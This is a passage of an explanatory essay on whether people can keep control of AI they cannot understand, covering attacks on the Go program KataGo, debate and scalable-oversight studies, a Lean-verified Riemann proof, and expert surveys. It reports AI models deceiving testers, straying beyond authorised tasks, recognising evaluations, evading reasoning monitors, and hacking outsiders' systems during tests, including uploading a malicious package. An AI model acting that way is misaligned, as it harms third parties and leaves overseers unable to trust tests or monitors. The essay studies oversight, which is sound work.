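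Defending KataGo has proved difficult. Its developers began to include the ring positions in 0.08 per cent of its training games, and after some months the old attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped known attacks, but new attacks got through. In one case, retraining an attacker took only 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

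The attackers had great advantages. They could practise against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked, losing did them no harm, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats. They also needed a machine to find the weakness, which professionals and enthusiasts had missed in three years of using the program. People facing a hostile AI at large would not have these advantages, but an AI system's developers do have copies of it and could look for weaknesses before releasing it. They would also have to worry about weaknesses in any AI they used as a guard, because a cleverer system might find those first.

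### Lessons from a stronger player

If people could learn what a superior machine knows, they might not have to rely on tricks. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess only by playing itself. They searched its internal workings for patterns that seemed to correspond to chess concepts, and looked for positions in which each concept determined the right move. They kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and that seemed absent from human play.

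Four top grandmasters then tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried more. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that no human had, but this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

The experiment is good evidence that at least some of what a superhuman system knows is incomprehensible only in practice, and that a few well-chosen examples can be enough to teach it. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because the researchers selected concepts that a weaker player could learn and so would have discarded anything that was impossible to teach. Four players are also too few to estimate reliably how much a grandmaster would usually gain. And the grandmasters learned to solve particular kinds of position, which is much less than playing as well as AlphaZero.

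The evidence from Go is on a much larger scale, but it comes from historical records rather than an experiment. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured the tension in each position, meaning how far the fate of each group of stones depended on what happened elsewhere on the board. Tension in human games rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 and has stayed close to the level in games between strong engines.

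The rise in tension began after 2008, when earlier Go programs were improving, so AlphaGo cannot fully explain it. High tension is also not the same as skill, since beginners' games have a lot of it and random moves produce even more. But in games played by professionals and engines, the tension comes from coordinating the whole board, while in beginners' games it comes from local fights. Professionals seem to have learned a style of play from machines that remain far stronger than they are.

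People have not learned to play as well as the engines. In balanced positions, people err steadily more often as the fights accumulate, while the engines' error rate stays low. People can now understand some of the engines' ideas but still can't apply them reliably under pressure.

### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Interactive proofs don't work for questions in ordinary language, so researchers have tried debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw in one system's argument can recognise it once the other, equally capable system points it out.

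In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, debate raised their score from 48 to 76 per cent.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of questions in the same year, again with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

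The successes therefore came mostly in experiments where the judges had less information than the debaters, rather than less intelligence. The human judges could easily have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. A judge facing a superhuman debater may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to tell which side is right.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game between an AI overseer and a stronger AI, and gives both Elo ratings. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10 per cent when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. All four rates fall further as the stronger AI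 improves.

The ordinary Elo formula gives the weaker side a 9.1 per cent chance of winning at a 400-point gap, so debate seems to help an overseer a good deal, while the war game hardly helps. But even in debate, the overseer fails almost half the time at that gap, and a superhuman intelligence might be thousands of points ahead of any human judge.

A chain of overseers can bridge a larger gap. People check a slightly stronger system, and if it proves trustworthy, it checks the next. Suppose that the final system is 800 points ahead of people, that the rules of the oversight game give each overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and that every check in the chain has to succeed.

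| Equal steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are each less likely to fail, but every added step is another chance of failure, so in this example four steps are best. Even then, the chain fails two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, dividing the gap would not help, because one step would succeed 1 per cent of the time and two steps slightly less often. People would therefore gain more from finding rules that favour the overseer than from adding overseers.

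### When experts disagree about the answer

Much important work has no definite winner, as a game of Go does, and no correct answers known to the researchers, as the questions in the debate experiments had. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such field in *TASTE* by asking experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their final scores, and the test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that they judged with strong confidence. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model agreed 60 per cent of the time.

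That is about 55 pairs out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in 25. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had tried hard, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model did very little reasoning. More effort might raise both figures.

A more serious problem is that the test can rank a judge who copies the experts above one who is better than they are. Suppose that the experts' recorded preferences are right 85 per cent of the time. A judge who was always right would agree with them 85 per cent of the time, while one who had learned to copy their habits, mistakes included, could score close to 100 per cent. Funding the proposals and seeing which ones worked could show which judge was better, but that might take years.

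## What cases from 2026 show about relying on what people cannot follow

A mathematical proof is easier to judge than a proposal for safety research, because a computer can check every step if somebody writes the proof out in enough detail. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the AI system made by his employer, Anthropic. Nobody had read all of it, but a day later other mathematicians certified it as correct.

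### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which holds information about how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, each of which has two coordinates. The hypothesis is that the first coordinate of all these other points is exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any given size strays as little as possible from the expected number. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

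Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof. He released 175,187 files written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They contain about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no explanatory comments. He first said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke and said the real length is about 60,000 pages.

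Reading the Lean version at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Even Alpöge, who had guided the approach, could not follow all of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Maier adds that he openly admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### How a computer checks a proof

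Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks each step of a proof against a fixed list of logical rules. If a file has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, the kernel will accept the conclusion that 12 is even. If the file has instead established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is even, the kernel will reject the conclusion that 12 is a multiple of 4, because that conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from those two facts.

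The rest of Lean, including the tools that help people and AI systems write proofs, can contain mistakes without causing Lean to accept a false theorem, because the kernel still checks every proof. Like an interactive proof, this method requires no trust in the prover, but the prover has to write out every step for the kernel to check.

The kernel itself could contain a mistake, so Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, in the hope that they won't share a bug. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this worked well for years, until AI became very good at finding bugs. In 2026, people briefly found many more bugs in the kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he thought something had to be done.

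He created a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The proof assumes ordinary set theory, as most mathematicians do. Con-leche was brand new when Alpöge released his files.

### What the Lean community examined

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, give four reasons for their "full confidence" in the proof:

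1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people built the whole collection without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The files prove that statement and not a different one. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched exactly.
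4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

The comparison with Mathlib matters because a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. If a file redefined the zeta function as one that is never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and every kernel would accept a short proof of it. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what its reader thinks.

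People therefore still had to understand the question. They could do this because the definition is one line long, although it depends on other definitions in Mathlib. The definition requires every point where the zeta function is zero, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have a first coordinate of 1/2 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who compiled these verification files, ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Michael Rubinstein did too, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The verdicts came from separate checking programs, so people don't have to rely only on Claude's claim that the result was correct, which would be a serious weakness. Anyone with a large enough computer can run these programs again. Con-leche took just over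 three minutes on Sutherland's machine.

The community also took steps to keep the files from interfering with the checks. A Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation, so the checkers worked from an exported copy without such code. Volunteers also built the files on a machine disconnected from the network.

### How the proof shrank

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a project that mapped the files and found that the final argument itself needed only 6.6 per cent of them. The rest built the tools it used, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. But the volunteers could remove only about 8 per cent of the code as unused, and their reduced version never compiled.

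On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. One edition has about 300,000 lines, with many explanations for human readers, and the other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line could finish the shorter edition in 26 working days.

People could know that the short argument was sound without comparing it with the other one. Rubinstein found that it proved exactly the same five theorems, which are the Riemann hypothesis and four statements that extend it to a wider family of functions. Six different kernels accepted it.

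The original was therefore unreadable mainly because of its length, much of which was unnecessary. Most of the shortening took five days, though people needed Claude's help. This is a good example of something incomprehensible in practice. Zador, who is not a mathematician, adds in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems to have used only kinds of mathematics that people already had. Nobody can be sure of this until somebody has worked through the whole argument.

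### How much mathematicians have explained

By early December, people could describe the outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the final result:

1. The hard part is to show that certain weighted sums over the primes never rise above a given limit, at every point of certain ranges that lie as far along the number line as one likes.
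2. If the zeta function were zero at a point whose first coordinate was greater than 1/2, those sums would have to break the limit somewhere. So there is no such point.
3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in mirrored pairs. A zero with first coordinate 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which the previous step rules out. All of them must therefore be at exactly 1/2.

A mathematician can follow the last two steps fairly easily. The estimate depends on a long chain of operations called theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand operations. Maier reports that Alpöge credits this idea to Claude.

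Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide reduces the key inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, and Rubinstein describes it as a work in progress. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. Both explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound, but neither fully explains why the bound holds.

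This may change soon. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

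### What people controlled and what they lacked

People had chosen the question more than a century earlier, and they also set the standard of proof. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, and the community answered them with four checks. People also decided whether to accept the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof when Radar Digital published *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) on 25 November.

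McBurnett reports Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can still safely use the theorem, and the thousands of results that assumed the hypothesis no longer depend on a guess. But until mathematicians understand the method, they will find it hard to see which other problems it might solve.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By this definition, Alpöge's files were not yet a proof when he released them. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, close to Park's argument that a country needs people who understand its mathematics. But this definition doesn't affect whether the theorem is true or whether people can rely on it.

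The case is strong evidence that people can control what they do with a superior reasoner's work without first understanding it. But the case was unusually easy, because the question had an exact answer, the checkers could test every step, and the proof was a file that did nothing while people examined it.

The method protects people only when they use it. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, and Torres notes that nobody had yet run the recommended tests on many of these results when Buzzard posted his questions. If machines produce results faster than people bother to check them, people could stop exercising control even though they have a good way to do so.

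### Proofs that people can read

Human experts have understood some of the other proofs that AI produced in 2026. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also read and understood the proof.

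In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. A three-by-three grid of points spaced one unit apart, for example, has 12 such pairs. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the disproof showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Nine mathematicians then rewrote the argument for human readers.

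People could teach these arguments to students and look for other uses of the ideas, which they cannot yet do with most of the Riemann proof. But understanding the Aaronson–Ambainis result gave them no more control over whether to accept or reject it, because they already had a certificate that it was correct. What they gained was new mathematics.

People who can read an argument may still not know whether it is sound. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, which set out to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Torres reports that Vakil added a note about eight hours after posting it, because readers using AI models had told him of problems in the argument.

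A readable explanation may also differ from the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen discuss OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The three found that the proof checked in Lean did not correspond to the written one, so a reader could understand the written proof in full and still not know why the Lean proof works.

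### A model that OpenAI did not release

Controlling an AI system is harder than checking the proofs it produces, because the system can act and developers have no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel for verifying everything it might do.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits what its makers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

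The company could decide this without knowing what inside the model caused the deception. Drug companies do much the same when they abandon a drug because it harmed people in a trial, even if nobody knows why it did. Vinge expected competition to make developers release more capable machines despite the danger, and this decision is a small counterexample. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

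The decision also depended on the model showing its bad behaviour during the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A test gives much less reassurance about a model that can recognise it, so catching one model's bad behaviour in tests is limited evidence that tests will catch the next model's. These findings do not mean that Astra had hidden goals.

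### Break-ins that were easy to understand

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers were measuring the models' hacking ability and had told them that everything around them was a simulation, but somebody had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. In one incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

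Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, not just been unlucky, because they had seen evidence that the systems were real, gave it too little weight, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

The failure came from an ordinary setup mistake and a model that continued despite signs that its target was real. A human security tester eager to finish the job might have done the same. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper doesn't need to understand a program because she runs it in a sealed environment. Anthropic's testers mistakenly thought their environment was sealed.

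If the testers had known how readily the models would dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, they might have checked the connection more carefully. But a simple check of the network would have prevented the break-ins even if no one had understood the models any better.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google had incidents similar to Anthropic's.

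### Why the risk was low

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was little risk that bad goals or behaviour in its models would lead to a catastrophe. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

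By this account, people were safe chiefly because the models lacked a decisive advantage in power. That protection will weaken as models improve, even if people understand the new models as well as the old ones. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

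### What developers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, rather than judging it only by its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain these networks completely, which has proved difficult. The team will instead concentrate on safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

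Developers therefore cannot fully explain their current models, even though none of these models is a superhuman intelligence. But partial understanding is becoming more useful. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools for models that the public uses. The team does not think they are reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence.

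A made-up example shows how a fairly good monitor can help without settling the matter. Suppose again that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a machine has bad goals, and that it can recognise every ordinary test. A monitor that reads its internal activity raises the alarm for 60 per cent of machines with bad goals and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of machines with good ones. If it raises no alarm, the probability that the machine has bad goals is

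(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

or about 1 in 22. This is better than 1 in 10, but few people would trust such a machine with a power grid. Running the same monitor again would not help if it missed the same thing each time. A different kind of monitor, with different blind spots, might.

### The combination nobody has reported

The cases cover three of the four combinations of having or lacking understanding and having or lacking control. Understanding here means following the argument in a proof, or knowing enough about what caused a model's behaviour to see why it happened.

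| | Control held | Control failed |
|---|---|---|
| People understood it | The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and the unit distance disproof | The break-ins during Anthropic's tests |
| People did not understand it | The Riemann proof when Alpöge released it, and GPT-6.1 Astra | None of these cases |

The Riemann proof and GPT-6.1 Astra show that people can keep control of things they don't understand, so step 3 of the inference is not true in general. The break-ins show that control can also fail when the behaviour is easy to understand. People who focus on making AI understandable could therefore miss simpler dangers, such as a badly configured network.

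The lack of known cases in which people lost control of a system they could not understand is weak evidence that such systems are safe. People are most likely to hear about a failure when they can see what went wrong. If a system that nobody understood had successfully deceived its developers, people would probably count it as a case in which control held.

None of these systems was far beyond humans in every field. Claude outpaced a leading mathematician, but it did not control the computers that checked the proof or the people who decided whether to accept it. A superhuman intelligence might be better than people at finding bugs in checkers, recognising when it is being tested, and persuading whoever runs the tests.

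## What forecasts and surveys say

Some kinds of forecast about a world with superhuman intelligence are much easier than others, but the strong version of Vinge's claim implies that all of them are impossible. If that were true, people could not forecast that such an intelligence would rule them either.

### Limits, averages and conditions

Details, such as what a greater mind will invent or how it will persuade someone, are the hardest things to forecast, and Vinge's claim is most convincing for them.

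Physical limits are easier. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that erased 10³⁰ bits a second would give off at least

10³⁰ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ = 2.9 × 10⁹ watts

or roughly the output of three large power stations. A clever machine might find ways to erase fewer bits, but it could not make each erasure cheaper at that temperature. An engineer can forecast this without understanding any of the machine's thoughts.

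People can also forecast averages without foreseeing individual events. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, can't tell which ones will burn. But it can expect about 100 fires and would be surprised by more than 130. The insurer's odds come from long records of earlier fires, though, and no such records exist for superhuman intelligence.

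A conditional forecast concerns what will happen if something else does. In Restrepo's economic model, for example, wages will stop rising if machines can do all the work and computing power keeps growing. Natural selection also allows conditional forecasts. Doctors can't predict which mutation will protect a bacterium from a drug, but if some bacteria are resistant and patients keep taking the drug, resistance will spread. Similarly, if companies keep copying whichever AI systems their customers prefer, later systems will tend to have more of whatever the customers liked, whether that was honesty or flattery. Such forecasts fail when their conditions stop holding, and a superhuman intelligence might be able to change those conditions.

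### Choosing a strategy without foreseeing the outcome

The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (2022) that being unsure what will happen is different from being unsure what to do. A chess player can't foresee how a game will go, but she knows not to give away pieces for nothing. Engineers on a large project expect problems they can't name in advance, and they usually get it built anyway.

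These examples have narrow aims, whereas Vinding asks what is good for all sentient beings over very long periods. He accepts that people will be less sure of their strategy when the aim is so broad, but thinks they will plausibly still be surer of it than of the outcome. In many video games, for instance, gathering resources, learning more and strengthening one's position is a good strategy however large the game is.

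Some philosophers reply that this overlooks unawareness, which means not having thought of some of the possible consequences. A chess player knows every way a game can end, and millions of earlier games have shown which habits win. Someone trying to improve the distant future has neither advantage. The consequences nobody has thought of may matter more than the ones people have considered, and there is no reason to assume that the good and bad ones cancel out. Around 1930, for example, manufacturers began to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators with CFCs, which are hardly toxic and don't burn. This looked like an improvement however the future turned out, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, a possibility nobody had considered.

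The reply is a strong objection to plans for the very distant future, because the people making them won't be able to see the results and correct them. It is a weaker objection to plans for controlling AI over the next few years. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the production of CFCs, after scientists noticed the danger and while factories could still switch to something else. Being able to notice and reverse mistakes helps even against dangers that nobody has thought of, unless the first mistake is irreversible.

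### Vinge's forecasts in December 2026

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It has not arrived yet, and four years of the forecast period remain.

Vinge also expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work on the way to superhuman intelligence, and he associated this with mass unemployment. He was right about what machines would learn to do, since they can now do some of the work of expert programmers and mathematicians. But the writer Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. At the end of 2025, people were using it for only 5.7 per cent of work tasks.

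His hopes for teams of people and computers have also partly come true. Alpöge and Claude were such a team, and so were Rubinstein and the three AI systems that helped him write his guide to their proof. But Alpöge could not keep up with Claude near the end, so such teams may be a temporary stage before machines work better alone.

These forecasts are all about the years before the Singularity, so they don't test what Vinge said about the world after it. His record so far makes him more credible on how quickly machines would improve than on who would end up in charge.

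### Forecasters who were too slow

Todd compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. The table includes some of his own forecasts, which were higher than most. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances very quickly.

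| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
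| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | 2026 |

Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world political events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. He reports that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, even though its revenue forecast was too low.

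Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he wasn't sure this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 per cent, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees the two-point rise and expects the same gain from 10 per cent will predict 12 per cent, when the trend leads to 20.

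Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. On a test of hacking ability, however, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasters were also too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking people for ranges they were 90 per cent confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could contain the right answer, whatever it was. He found similar overconfidence on all his questions.

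Most of these errors were about speed, so people who hope to work out how to control a superhuman intelligence before it arrives may have less time than most experts have told them. But these forecasts were about test scores and revenue, and errors there are only weak evidence about how well the same people can foresee a loss of control.

### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey had separate questions about understanding and control.

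In the survey, 912 respondents estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able "to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". The system would have to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people could understand, though the decision itself could be wrong. Twenty per cent gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance of between 10 and 40 per cent.

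Participants also estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each answering one of three versions of the question:

| Cause in the question | People asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

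The last row should not be the highest, because a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. Yet people who read the narrower question gave higher answers, and a difference in means this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The researchers also expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis in 27, though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis three years later.

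Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI researchers objected to how the survey framed its questions and to the funding of AI Impacts, the group that ran it. Some of the money came from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI catastrophes. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three questions and 10 per cent for the other. This is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but all four questions asked people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe they might not have brought up themselves.

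Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. Worried researchers may still have been more likely to respond.

### Whether the two kinds of pessimism go together

In their main results, Grace and colleagues do not report whether the researchers who were pessimistic about understanding were also pessimistic about control. But the totals do allow a rough minimum for how many were pessimistic only about understanding. Eighty per cent gave no better than even odds that users would know a system's true reasons. At least half of those asked about control put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or less. The survey assigned these questions at random, so the two groups should have had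 similar views. The share of researchers who would give both answers is therefore at least about

80% + 50% − 100% = 30%

These researchers doubt that users will understand AI but think a catastrophe from losing control of it is fairly unlikely. These views can be consistent, because the question about understanding concerns typical systems in 2028, while the question about catastrophe concerns the worst results of losing control of later systems. Someone who expected people to lose control to an AI that treated them well would also give catastrophe a low probability.

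The survey's respondents also rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits in 2043. Sixty-nine per cent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would often surprise people with their behaviour. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below even odds. Researchers do not seem to assume that an unpredictable system will also try to take over.

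Separate questions can't show whether people think incomprehension causes a loss of control. Suppose that two experts both see an 80 per cent chance that people won't understand future AI and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent if people don't understand AI and 2 per cent if they do:

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%

The second respondent thinks the risk is 10 per cent whether or not humans can understand the intelligence. Both would give the same answer to the survey, although the first thinks the risk is six times as high if humans cannot understand it.

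A survey could ask for the conditional forecasts directly, but even the first expert may not believe that incomprehension causes the danger. She may think that the AI systems people can't understand will also be the most capable, and that their capability makes them dangerous. To find out, the survey would have to ask her to compare two equally capable systems, only one of which people understood.

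AI may help answer such questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. These forecasts are harder to score because only one of the two conditions ever occurs.

Expert opinion is more useful for judging an argument's premises than whether its conclusion follows. AI researchers know from their own work how hard it is to explain what their systems do, so their doubts about understanding AI are good evidence that people won't understand it in practice. But whether people can control what they don't understand also depends on institutions, incentives and the balance of power, and AI researchers have no special expertise in those. An inference with a counterexample is also invalid however many experts accept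 it.

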